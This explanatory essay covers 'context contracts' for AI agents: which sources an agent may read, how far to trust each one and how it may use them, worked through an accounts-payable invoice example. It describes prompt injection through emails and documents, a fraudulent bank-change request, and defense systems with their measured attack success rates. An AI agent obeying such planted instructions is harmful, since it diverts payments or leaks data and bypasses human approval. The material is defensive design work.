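# Context contracts for AI agents: specifying what information an agent may access, trust and use

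## What a context contract is and what it has to settle

A context contract is an explicit, checkable agreement that specifies which sources an AI agent may read, how far it may trust each one, and what it may use the information for. Companies need these agreements because they now let agents read their mail, databases and documents and then act on what they find, for example by paying a bill or reconfiguring a server. The term has no standard definition, and writers use it to mean different things. The ideas behind it are older, and most come from computer security, the management of shared data and work on privacy.

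### How an agent's context comes together

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, the *harness*, which gives the model text and carries out the actions the model selects. The agent's *context* is everything the harness gives the model at one step. The model has only this context and its training to work from. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes the usual contents: instructions, as much of the conversation as the harness retains, lessons from earlier sessions, and outside information that the harness assembles before each call to the model. A *context source* is any place from which text or data enters the context.

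*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) models this repeated assembly as a series of rounds. In each round, the harness sends the model the current context, and the model answers with some reasoning and perhaps a request to use a tool, such as a database search. The harness may check the request or ask the user to approve it. Then it runs the tool and adds all or part of the result to the context for the next round. Some sources enter the context only at launch, and others enter while the agent is running. A harness may also save context to storage as "memory" and load it again in a later session, often without the user noticing. A sentence from a March email can therefore still affect the agent's decisions in June.

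Information from outside sources often reaches the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for supplying context to language models. The application acts as a client to one or more servers. According to *ContextNest* (2026), a paper on governing the documents agents read, a server can offer tools to call, resources to read and prompt templates to reuse.

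A protocol of this kind specifies how to make a call but mostly leaves open whether the agent should make it. (MCP has an authorization specification, but Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the scopes it standardizes as coarse-grained.) For this reason, Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agents need contracts as well as protocols. Being able to send an email or delete a database does not give an agent the authority to do so for every goal.

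### One invoice, three open questions

An accounts-payable agent, for example, pays a company's suppliers. It can read a payment policy, a vendor directory, purchase orders, inbound email and the team chat, and it can make payments and send email. An invoice for 7,200 euros arrives by email, and the sender asks for payment to a new bank account that is not in the vendor directory. The current policy requires a person to approve any payment above 5,000 euros, but the agent can also find an archived version that sets the limit at 10,000 euros.

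The agent has all the access it needs, and access does not tell it how to handle this invoice.

"The payment policy" refers to two documents with different limits, and the invoice amount, 7,200 euros, falls between those limits. If the harness loads the archived version, the payment counts as routine and goes out without anyone reviewing it. Someone also has to define the agent's *data scope*, the set of records, fields and systems it may read for a task. That includes deciding whether it needs the team chat to process one invoice.

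The directory and the email give different bank account numbers. *Evidential trust* is how far the agent may rely on a source to be correct and current, and recency does not settle it. The email is the newest thing the agent has read about this vendor. Its number may well be right, since vendors do change banks, but a fraudster would send the same email.

Whether the email may direct the agent is a separate question of *instruction authority*. Conventional programs keep the code they execute apart from the data they process. Foster points out that an agent interprets a web page or an email with the same machinery it uses for its user's instructions, so nothing in the structure marks one as a command and the other as an observation. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, planting text that redirects the agent when the agent reads it. The text can be in a web page, an email,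 a document or a tool's response (Zheng and Yang, 2026, *CONTINUITY*).

A source can merit one kind of trust without the other. A purchase-order system may be reliable about what the company ordered and still have no authority to raise the approval limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a trusted directory, which may supply the evidence that identifies an authorized recipient but does not gain a role in approving further disclosures by doing so. Conversely, a manager who is entitled to instruct the agent may misremember an account number.

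Nobody can assign either kind of trust to a sentence of unknown origin, which is why *provenance* matters. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, in which version, and what happened to it on the way. For a running agent, *ContextNest* describes this as knowing which documents informed a particular interaction, who wrote them, and whether anyone has tampered with them since. *Context Engineering* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep the record. Developers building a multi-agent system saw in the logs that an agent had made a wrong decision, but without provenance data they could not work out which fragment of context had led to it.

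The last question is how the agent may use information. Suppose the sender writes again and asks which account the company has on file. The agent may read the directory and send mail, so neither permission prevents it from answering. But the company put bank details in the directory to pay vendors, not to share them with anyone who writes in. Zhou and Zhang observe that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. The *permitted use* of information covers the purposes it may serve, the people who may receive it and the inferences the agent may draw from it.

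Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called it "putting strings on information", meaning keeping some control over information after its release. In their example, a tax adviser needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They reported that few computer systems could attach such strings and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

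Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished the unauthorized release of information, a failure of *confidentiality*, from its unauthorized modification, a failure of *integrity*. Both could happen in the invoice example. The agent could breach confidentiality by mailing out the stored bank details, and an outsider's email could compromise the payment's integrity by changing the account that receives the money. Protection against one does little to prevent the other, since an agent that never discloses anything can still send a payment to a thief's account.

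Human approval also doesn't fix every earlier error. A manager who sees "7,200 euros, known vendor" and clicks yes has satisfied the policy, but the money still goes to the wrong account.

### A term with several owners

The phrase "context contract" reached many engineers through a newsletter. In the summer of 2026 Sayali, in *Your AI agent needs a context contract*, described an agent that reviews a change to a company's infrastructure. It has the live configuration, an old architecture diagram, several runbooks (written operating procedures), a recent incident ticket and a chat thread about a temporary workaround. It has plenty of context and no idea which part to believe. Sayali's contract consists of three rules that the team writes before the work starts:

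- Which source is authoritative. The team ranks them, for example live system state first, then version-controlled configuration, approved runbooks, incident and change records, and informal discussion last.
- How fresh the information must be. Troubleshooting may need device state from the last few minutes, capacity planning can live with yesterday's data, and a policy document may stay valid for months. If the available material is too old, the agent flags it.
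- What happens when sources conflict. If live state and the approved source of truth disagree, the agent stops, shows the conflict and asks for human review.

These rules would handle the invoice case well. The ranking would put the current policy above the archived one, and the conflict rule would stop the payment once the email and the directory disagreed. But all three rules concern evidential trust. They do not limit what the agent reads or settle whether it should follow instructions in an email, and they would let it email the directory entry to anyone who asked.

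An older use of the phrase covers more of that ground. *Trust-based context contract models for the internet of things* (Machara, Chabridon and Taconet, 2013) proposed context contracts for networks of sensors and applications whose owners never meet. "Context" meant data about a person's or object's situation, such as a location. *Enhancing context data distribution for the internet of things* (Lim, Marie and colleagues, 2016) describes working software based on the idea. Data producers state the quality they can guarantee and their privacy requirements, which cover the purpose of use, who may see the data and for how long. Consumers state the quality they need and the privacy they promise in return. The software delivers only data that matches both sides' terms. In the paper's scenario, an asthma patient visiting Paris shares an approximate location in general and a precise one in a medical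 emergency, so the terms vary with the purpose. Sayali does not cite this work, and the two uses appear to be independent.

Similar terms add to the confusion. Zheng and Yang write of "security-context contracts" between the components of an agent system. Each component declares what it assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, and which security facts it must pass on unchanged. The "data-use contract" in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) governs an agent's reads from company data and rechecks versions and policies at the time of use. *Agent Contracts* (2026) is mainly about budgets for computation and other resources.

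In the broader sense used here, a context contract is an explicit, checkable agreement on which information sources an agent may use, how much it should trust each one, and what it may do with the information. Making the terms checkable is the hard part. "Be careful with emails from vendors" is sound advice, but nobody can test whether an agent has followed it. A program can check a term such as "Pay only into accounts listed in the vendor directory" before a payment, and an auditor can check it afterward.

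### What the word "contract" brings with it

Programmers borrowed the word "contract" from commerce decades ago. Bertrand Meyer, who developed Design by Contract, held that the quality of individual components is not enough in a large system. In *Design by Contract*, an interview with Venners, he proposes "an explicit roster of mutual obligation and benefits" for every interaction between two elements. The roster has three kinds of entry. A *precondition* is what the caller must ensure before it calls a piece of code. A *postcondition* is what that code guarantees in return. An *invariant* is a condition that holds throughout. A program can test each of them as it runs, and when a test fails, the kind of entry shows which side broke the contract.

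The method assumes that identical inputs produce identical outputs, which is not guaranteed with language models. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) therefore adapts each entry. Preconditions become the evidence the agent must have and the authority its caller must hold. Postconditions become a set of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to act or handing the case to a person. Invariants become prohibitions enforced outside the model. For the invoice, a precondition would be that the agent has the current policy and the vendor's directory entry in its context. Acceptable outcomes would include paying into the listed account, or referring the invoice to a person and stating the mismatch. The invariant is that no payment above 5,000 euros goes out without approval.

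The other ancestor is the *data contract*. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, traces the concept to the data engineer Andrew Jones in 2021. Segner and Moses, in *The Desperate Need For An “Agent Contract”*, write that it addressed the problem of software engineers changing the data their systems produced and unknowingly breaking other teams' reports and models. In their book on data contracts, Sanderson, Freeman and Schmidt (2025) describe how the data's producers and consumers document what the data should look like, name an owner, and use automated checks to catch violations when someone changes the code. IBM also includes the data's intended purpose and legal limits on its use in the contract. Jones (2024), in *Bringing producers and consumers together with data contracts*, insists that producers and consumers should work out the contract together, and advises against making the process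 too formal.

Segner and Moses, writing for a company that sells data monitoring, apply the idea to agents. Their "agent contract" records which files an agent may refer to, who owns them, how a newer version is marked as replacing an older one, and how fresh the data must be. They add that it does not matter what the contract is called.

There is more reason to write all this down for an agent than for a human reader. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* describes the properties agents need from data as jobs that people used to do without thinking, and warns that without them an agent "fails confidently". A clerk who opened the 10,000-euro policy would probably notice the word "archive" in the folder name, or remember that the limit had come down. Some data standards have begun to support this, and *ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1* (2026) recommends adding instructions and constraints for AI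 to existing data contracts.

### Prompts, legal agreements and access lists

A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the harness places in the context ahead of the user's request. It can contain every term of a context contract, and it makes sense to tell the model the rules it works under. But the prompt is only text in the context, so an email that contradicts it can also influence what the model does. Song treats the prompt as an implementation detail behind the contract, so engineers may reword it or switch models while the contract remains the standard for judging the result. For terms that matter, the contract also needs an *enforcement point*, which is code outside the model that can block a read, a tool call or a disclosure. Foster argues that nobody can realistically prove that a model will never propose a forbidden action, but engineers can build the surrounding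 system to block it.

Legal agreements about agents address different concerns from context contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 1* (2025) covers who owns an agent's results and whether the vendor may disclaim responsibility for wrong ones, and *Part 2* (2025) covers who must keep up with changing regulation and what audit rights the customer gets. The two kinds of document can overlap. Loyal Agents' *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2* limits the agent to the minimum data necessary for its task and makes the provider liable if the agent exceeds its authorized scope. The liability clause gives the user a claim after the damage is done. To prevent the damage, someone has to translate "minimum data necessary" into a list of records that software can check. Saltzer and Schroeder classed legal agreements as external mechanisms.

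A context contract most closely resembles an *access-control list*, which records who may access a given object. The contract needs such lists and borrows their vocabulary. A *principal* is an entity that can hold authority. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability, and Zhou and Zhang count users, agents and services as principals. A *permission* is one specific allowed operation, such as reading purchase orders. A *grant* gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The accounts-payable agent has a permission to make payments, but its grant for this invoice lets it pay only up to 5,000 euros by itself, so paying 7,200 euros requires an approval. An access-control list doesn't account for purpose or rank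 sources. Its entry for the vendor directory is the same whether the agent looks up an account to pay a vendor or to satisfy a stranger's curiosity.

Two principles govern how to use these instruments. The first, *least privilege*, which Seamons traces to a 1974 paper by Saltzer, requires every program to run with the smallest amount of privilege that lets it finish the job. It is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because the user states a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, and Zhou and Zhang stress that different plans need different access. To confirm a vendor's account, for example, the agent could read one directory entry or search years of email. Whoever writes the contract has to choose between those plans before they can determine the smallest privilege the agent needs.

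*Complete mediation* is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, quoted in Bartoli's *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. Liu and colleagues spell out that this means every access, not only the first. Suppose a manager approves the 7,200 euros in the morning for the account in the directory, and the payment is due to leave in the afternoon. If the account number in the payment order changes over lunch, a system that checked only the morning's request will send the money anyway.

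## Listing what an agent can read and limiting it to the task

A contract can only govern sources that the people writing it know about. The company that runs the accounts-payable agent connected the mailbox and the vendor directory itself, but the harness adds other sources, such as memory files and descriptions of installed tools, which perhaps nobody at the company has looked at. The first step is therefore to list everything the agent can read. The second step, which is harder, is to cut that list down to what one task requires.

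### What twelve harnesses load

For *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, University of Illinois researchers built a tool called CORA to find every source of text that reaches the model in 12 harnesses. Most are coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. CORA first has a language model read a harness's source code and list candidate sources. Language models sometimes invent such sources, so CORA then tests each candidate by planting a random string in it, starting the harness, and checking whether the string appears in the request the harness sends to its model.

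CORA identified 463 sources and verified that someone could put text of their own choosing into 282 of them. It excluded another 161, mostly because nobody can put arbitrary text into them (a harness's built-in instructions, for instance), and could not set up a working test for the remaining 20. The verified sources average 23.5 per harness, from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw.

Configuration files account for 97 of the 282 (34.4%). Third-party components, such as tool servers and *skills* (reusable packages of instructions and code), account for 79 (28.0%), memory and instruction files for 68 (24.1%), and the environment in which the agent runs for 38 (13.5%). The last group is easy to overlook. For example, when Claude Code starts in a folder under version control, it puts the five most recent commit messages into the context. Gemini CLI and Cline load the names of the files in the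 working folder, which were probably not chosen with an agent in mind.

An accounts-payable agent may have fewer sources than these harnesses, which mostly serve programmers. CORA also counts the same kind of file once for each level at which a harness looks for it. But it misses some sources. The team spent 40 hours listing the sources of Codex and Gemini CLI by hand, and CORA found 28 of the 30 for Codex and 38 of the 42 for Gemini CLI. A company working from documentation alone will probably miss some too. The researchers want vendors to publish a "context manifest" for each harness, much as some software comes with a list of its components.

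The researchers describe each source by its content, role and scope. The *role* is a priority label, such as "system", "user" or "tool", and model vendors train their models to prefer the higher label when instructions conflict. The *scope* is how far the source reaches: one session, one project, or everything the user does on that machine. (This differs from a task's data scope.) Almost two-thirds of the verified sources, 183, enter with the system label, the highest. Only 27 last for one session. Labels for the same kind of source also vary between harnesses. Project instruction files carry the user label in Codex and Claude Code and the system label in Cline, OpenCode and four others, so a team that switches harnesses can change the priority of its files without editing them. In all 12 harnesses, the researchers got text from a less trusted or shorter-lived source into a more trusted or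 longer-lived one, which is a good reason to record role and scope in the inventory.

The list also needs a column for what each third-party component can do. *SkillScope* (2026) analyzes skills for actions that go beyond the user's task, and reports that 6,590 of 68,312 real-world skills, just under one in ten, had more privilege than the task required.

### Whether the data can support the task

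A source may exist and still be useless for the decision at hand. A database can declare a field for account numbers that half its records leave blank. Song, whose method adapts Design by Contract to agents, therefore has the team look at real records before anyone approves the contract. There are five things to check, and all of them matter for the invoice:

- What the data means, and in which units. The team confirms this with the data's owner and doesn't guess from column names. If purchase orders exclude tax and invoices include it, an order for 6,000 euros and an invoice for 7,200 euros agree at a tax rate of 20%.
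- How the source records nothing. A true zero, a blank field, a missing row and a failed lookup can all look alike by the time they reach the agent.
- Coverage and freshness, meaning which vendors the directory includes and how often someone updates it.
- Which source prevails when two disagree. The owners of the data decide this, and the contract's ranking of sources records it.
- What the agent's own account can read. An analyst who tests the directory under a personal login may see fields that the agent can't, or miss the fact that the agent's account opens the payroll folder too.

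The second check deserves the most attention because a failed lookup can look like an empty result. Suppose the directory times out when the agent looks up the vendor, and the tool returns an empty field. The agent may then conclude that the company has no account on file and that nothing conflicts with the number in the email. Song wants every required lookup to carry one of four statuses: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If any required item is not resolved, the agent must name it and either decline to decide or pass the case to a person.

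Before release, the team also classifies each item of evidence as available, derivable with the owners' approval, unavailable, or not yet verified. Any item not yet verified blocks the release. Song gives worked examples but no controlled experiment, so it is unclear how many failures these checks prevent. However, the checks take little effort, and a team that skips them will probably find the same problems in production.

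For the accounts-payable agent, the inventory might look like this:

| Source | When it enters the context | Who can change it | What the checks turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and settings | Every task, at launch | The company's engineers | Nothing unusual |
| Tool descriptions | Every task, at launch | Whoever maintains each tool | One tool comes from an outside supplier |
| Saved memory | Every task, at launch | The agent, during earlier tasks | Contains sentences from old vendor emails |
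| Payment policy | When the agent looks it up | The finance department | Two versions, with limits of 5,000 and 10,000 euros |
| Vendor directory | When the agent looks it up | Purchasing staff | A failed lookup returns a blank account field |
| Purchase orders | When the agent looks them up | Purchasing staff | Amounts exclude tax |
| Inbound email | When a message arrives, or on search | Anyone who has the address | The agent's account opens the whole mailbox |
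| Team chat | When the agent searches it | All employees | Mostly unrelated to payments |

### Permissions follow from the plan

A natural next step would be to go down the table and strike out whatever the agent doesn't need. But what it needs depends on the plan it chooses, and Zhou and Zhang state this dependence as a rule. Take all the plans that would achieve the user's goal well enough. For each plan π, let A(π) be the set of permissions that the plan requires, and let G be the set of permissions in the current grant. The agent should choose a plan for which

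A(π) ⊆ G

that is, a plan that requires nothing outside the grant.

Their example is an assistant that has to prepare a report. One plan processes a few approved records on the company's own machines, and another fetches a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. If the assistant starts from the second plan, every permission on its list may be necessary for that plan. A program that removes unnecessary permissions would then find none to remove, even though the plan needs more access than the task does.

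The rule also settles whether the accounts-payable agent should read one directory entry or search years of email. The search might be more thorough, but it requires access to the whole mailbox, including correspondence with every other vendor. If the grant covers only the directory entry and the one email, reading the entry passes the test and searching the mailbox fails.

When several plans pass, Zhou and Zhang propose that the system weigh how much access and disclosure each plan requires, its running cost, and its burden on the user. When none passes, the system can request a specific extension of the grant, offer a more limited result, or ask the user to clarify the goal.

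An agent often has to look around before it knows which plans are feasible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and the rest of the work afterward. For the invoice, the agent would first get permission to read the email and then, once it knows which vendor is involved, to read that vendor's records.

Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. One plan may need a sensitive file inside the company, and another may need to send harmless-looking data to an outside service. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) covers cases like this, where either permission would be enough and neither contains the other. It also points out that the reviewers of one benchmark for over-privileged agents discarded cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous, so the benchmark tests only clear comparisons. Someone at the company has to decide the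 unclear cases, and the contract is a reasonable place to record the decision.

### Four ways to derive the limit

The grant traditionally comes from hand-written rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool, state conditions on its arguments, and allow or forbid the call. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule could allow a payment if the account matches the directory and the amount is at most 5,000 euros.

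Nobody can write such rules in advance for every request a user might make. In Progent, people write only the standing rules that apply to all tasks. A language model drafts the rest from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. To keep the model from controlling security on its own, a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) checks each proposed change. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. For instance, after the agent has read the directory, the model can narrow the payment rule to one account without approval. If an email leads the model to propose adding a second account, the solver flags the change as an expansion that needs approval.

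Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers have planted instructions in the data. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and hand-written rules cut it to zero. These figures are dated because the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, released a year later, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defense and 0.5% with Progent. The main tests also assumed a careless user who approves every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a more careful user would have had little to review.

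Progent's results apply more to what an agent does than to what it reads, because the researchers let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task requires.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that lets a language model write the whole policy but restricts what that model may read. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and some *trusted context* that the developer selects. In the prototype, this context included email addresses, the date and the names of folders and files. Because the policy model never receives the text of incoming emails, that text can't influence the policy. Each rule comes with a written reason for people to audit, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

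The evaluation covered only 20 office tasks on a Linux machine and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. Under a fixed policy that prohibited every change to files or mail, it completed none. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email requesting all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails.

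They name two limits of the approach. The policy is no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that sees only trusted context can't anticipate actions that depend on untrusted data. The second limit affects the invoice task. The vendor's name is in the email, so a policy writer that isn't allowed to read the email can't restrict the agent to that vendor's directory entry. It can also be unclear what belongs in the trusted context. The prototype trusted file names, but an outsider chooses the name of any attachment they send.

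A third approach computes permissions from the agent's plan. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with *OAuth scopes*, the permission categories that services such as Gmail or Slack offer to outside applications. Each scope covers a set of operations, and an operation may fall under several scopes, as 24 of 37 do in Google Calendar. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of operations it allows, then looks for the combination with the lowest total weight that covers every operation in the plan. Suppose one step of a plan is covered by a scope of three operations, another step by a scope of four, and both steps by a scope of five. Choosing the narrowest scope for each step would allow up to seven operations, so MiniScope would choose the broader scope, which allows five. If the user hasn't yet granted the chosen scopes, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow them once,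 for the session or permanently.

MiniScope's calculation is exact and adds 1–6% to the running time. On the same task, the best proprietary language models of 2025 found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and two open models found it in 20–34%. The requests were synthetic but targeted ten real applications. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

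MiniScope depends on the quality of the scopes and on how it measures their breadth. It counts operations and not data, so it treats a scope for the user's own calendar events and a scope for public events as equivalent, because both allow the same operations. A scope with one operation that transfers money would count as narrower than a scope with ten operations that read reports. Developers can substitute another measure. MiniScope also fits permissions to any plan the agent submits, however intrusive, which is the weakness Zhou and Zhang describe.

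Unlike these three, *Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) is mainly concerned with keeping information from the model. Its AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, the *minimizer*, reads the user's task and data and passes on only the items the task requires. The second talks to the outside party and has only those items, so it can't reveal the rest, whatever the outside party says.

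*AirGapAgent* (2024) tested its design on invented user profiles. In one experiment, a Gemini Ultra agent with access to the full profile protected 94% of the information it should have kept private, but only 45% after a single manipulative question. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. The model is now outdated, but the protection comes from the architecture and should carry over to newer models. This depends mainly on how well the minimizer judges what the task requires. The results also depend on the profiles being tidy lists of fields and values, whereas company email is much less structured. *ToolMinimize* (2026) extends the idea to tool calls, removing sensitive personal data that the tool doesn't require.

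A minimizer also cannot withhold information that the task requires. The accounts-payable agent needs the account number on file to compare it with the one in the email. Once the number is in the context, only a rule about its use can keep the agent from revealing it to the sender.

The four systems' percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that the field has no agreed criteria for least privilege. It recommends counting wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. Conseca led to two fewer completed tasks out of 20, while MiniScope's drawback was mostly interruptions.

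Hand-written rules look like the best base for the accounts-payable agent. The agent does one kind of job, the rules are few, and the finance department's policy already contains most of them. Generated policies are more useful for a general assistant, whose next request could be anything.

### What a token can express

However a company sets its limit, it has to express that limit in a form that the services holding the data understand. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without learning the user's password. The user approves a set of scopes, and the service issues an *access token* that carries them. The application presents the token with each request.

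The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach their tools, builds its authorization on OAuth. The July 2026 version of its *Authorization* specification makes authorization optional and applies to servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A server that runs on the same machine and communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment instead.

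Where the specification applies, it helps a context contract by tying each token to one server and letting a client start with limited access. The client has to name the server when it requests a token, and a server must reject tokens meant for another, so a token for the vendor directory can't be used at the payment service. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse it and list the missing scopes, and the client can then go back to the user for a broader token. The specification calls this process *step-up authorization*.

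A scope, however, is a label such as "files:read", and the server determines what it covers. A scope for reading the directory normally gives access to every vendor's entry. Zhu and colleagues note that in Slack, permission to send a message typically lets an application write to anyone in the workspace. Like an entry in an access-control list, a scope doesn't state the purpose of the access. It also doesn't specify how fresh a document must be or how far to trust it.

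A server can get somewhat further, because the specification lets it choose the required scopes based on a request's arguments. The payment service could require an extra scope for any amount above 5,000 euros. The 7,200-euro payment would then trigger a step-up request, and a person would have to agree. But the specification doesn't define how the service that issues tokens works, so it doesn't guarantee that the person is the right manager. It also advises clients to keep their earlier scopes when they request new ones. The broader token would therefore also cover the next large invoice, until it expires or someone revokes it. *CreepScope* (2026) examines this kind of leftover authority and distinguishes between authorizing each step correctly and withdrawing permissions once the task no longer needs them.

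The client's first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't specify which scopes that request needs, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. According to the specification, that list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but the server's operator writes it and may include more.

Some widely used products have over-broad tokens. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with those their tools needed, and found excess permissions in six configurations. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough. For Google Calendar, the figures were 12 and 5. Both connectors were described as read-only, but their tokens allowed the holder to change and delete emails and calendar events. Claude's Google Drive connector was also described as read-only,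 but included an optional scope for changing and deleting files. The vendors may have changed these settings since. Excess permissions like these do no harm and go unnoticed until an agent makes a mistake or follows the wrong instructions.

According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies that build their own agents typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, enough for every tool its role might need. Noyan argues for changing this because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however badly it reasons.

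### The reduced scope for one invoice

Since a token can't express most of the limits that the invoice calls for, the harness or the services themselves have to apply them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes several levels at which to cut: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments it may pass, and how much of the result reaches the model. (A further level concerns subordinate agents.) Applied to the inventory, the cuts might be these:

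| Source or tool | Access before | Access for this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Payment policy | All versions | The current version |
| Vendor directory | All vendors and all fields | This vendor's name and account number, read-only |
| Purchase orders | All orders | The order that the invoice cites, if it belongs to this vendor |
| Inbound email | The whole mailbox | This message and its attachment |
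| Team chat | All channels | None |
| Saved memory | Everything from earlier tasks | None |
| Payments | Any account and any amount | The account in the directory, up to 5,000 euros; larger amounts go to a reviewer |
| Outgoing email | Any recipient | None; the agent reports to the reviewer through the approval queue |

The system prompt and the tool descriptions stay, although the harness can drop the descriptions of tools that this task doesn't use.

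The agent gets access in two stages. At first it may read only the email and the policy. The harness then opens the records for the vendor and order named in the invoice. An outsider's message therefore influences which records the agent sees, which is unavoidable when the job is answering invoices. But the message can give the agent access to only one vendor's name and account number and one order, and the agent has no means of sending them outside the company.

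With this grant, the agent can carry out the whole plan. It reads the invoice, finds the order, and confirms that the amounts agree after tax. It then finds that the account numbers differ. The amount is above the limit in any case, so the agent passes the invoice to a reviewer and reports the mismatch. If the sender writes back to ask which account the company has on file, the agent cannot reply.

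Read-only access to the directory matters because an agent that could edit the entry could replace the account number, pay into "the account in the directory", and still satisfy the payment rule.

With a smaller scope, the agent can miss relevant information. If a colleague wrote in the team chat last week that this vendor was changing banks and that she had confirmed it by phone, the agent won't find that message, and the reviewer will have to. If this happens often, the company can let the agent request a search of one purchasing channel, limited to the vendor's name and subject to the reviewer's approval. The company can then log how often reviewers grant these requests to judge whether the original limit was too tight.

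## Deciding how far to trust each source

The accounts-payable agent now reads only the email, the vendor's directory entry, one purchase order and the payment policy. The email and the directory still give different account numbers. Access limits don't determine which number the agent should believe or whose requests it should follow.

The contract needs separate entries for evidential trust and instruction authority, because a single trust level per source, such as "high" or "low", can't cover both. The vendor's email is the best evidence the company has of how much the vendor is charging, so rating it "low" would throw away information the agent needs. Rating it "high" would let the same email change the account that receives the money. Evidential trust can also differ from one fact to another within the same message.

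### Choosing within a grant and expanding it

The authority a source needs depends on the decision it influences. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between resolving a choice that the grant leaves open and expanding the grant. The agent can resolve an open choice using evidence that suits the question, but it needs a source authorized to make changes before it can expand the grant.

In their example, an agent is granted permission to send a report to a partner's contact but has to find out who that is. It looks in a trusted directory and finds Alice. This identifies the recipient without expanding the grant, which already covered the partner's contact. The agent then retrieves a document containing a request to copy Bob as well. Bob may really be working on the project, but sending him the report would disclose it to someone outside the grant.

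A simple test is whether the grant allowed the action before the agent read the text. Opening the order cited in the vendor's emailed invoice passes, because the grant lets the agent open whichever order the invoice cites. Paying into the new account given in the email fails, because the agent may pay only into accounts in the directory. It would fail even if the agent were almost certain that the email was genuine, because believing the sender doesn't give the sender authority over the company's payments.

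Restricting the form of the answer doesn't help either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". An attacker has no room to plant instructions, but a "yes" can still result in confidential data leaving the company. The authority to say yes has to come from a grant to the approver or from an authorized decision procedure. If a supplier form has a box marked "bank details verified", an agent should give no weight to a tick from the supplier, but may be able to give considerable weight to one from the purchasing manager.

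A company can authorize some changes of course in advance, so that a person doesn't have to approve each one. Zhou and Zhang give the example of following a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions. The agent could use the finance manager's list to decide which approved invoices to pay first. Paying a new payee on the list would fall outside the set, so the agent would have to ask.

An agent can easily lose these roles when it summarizes. Suppose a manager approves the payment to the account on file, and the agent then notes "vendor has changed banks, payment approved". The note no longer shows that the bank change is only a claim from an email, or that the manager, who was entitled to approve the payment, approved it only to the account on file. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each generated claim to the original statement and recording which decisions its source may influence.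 A program could then check whether the statement supports the claim and whether the source had the authority to make it. They consider this an open research problem because the links are hard to maintain once an agent combines or rewrites claims from several sources.

### Ranking, age and conflict

Sayali's three rules on ranking, freshness and conflicts are a starting point for evidential trust, but they are not detailed enough to apply to an invoice.

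The contract should rank sources separately for each fact that matters to the decision, because the best source for one fact may not be the best for another. Sayali suggests ranking approved runbooks above incident records, but also mentions runbooks that the latest incident has proved incomplete. In that case, the incident record is the better source. For the invoice, the purchase order is the best source on what the company ordered, and the email is the best source on what the vendor is billing.

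The contract should also prevent the agent from counting the same evidence twice. If an email gives a new account number and a colleague posts the same number in the team chat, the colleague may have copied it from the email. In that case, the chat message doesn't independently confirm the number.

Song's template for a contract limits the age of equipment readings to 15 minutes. The date from which the age is counted also matters. The agent may have looked up the vendor's account two seconds ago when nobody has confirmed the entry with the vendor for three years. For bank details, the useful date is that of the last confirmation. If the directory doesn't record that date, the company has to add a field for it or accept that it can't enforce an age limit.

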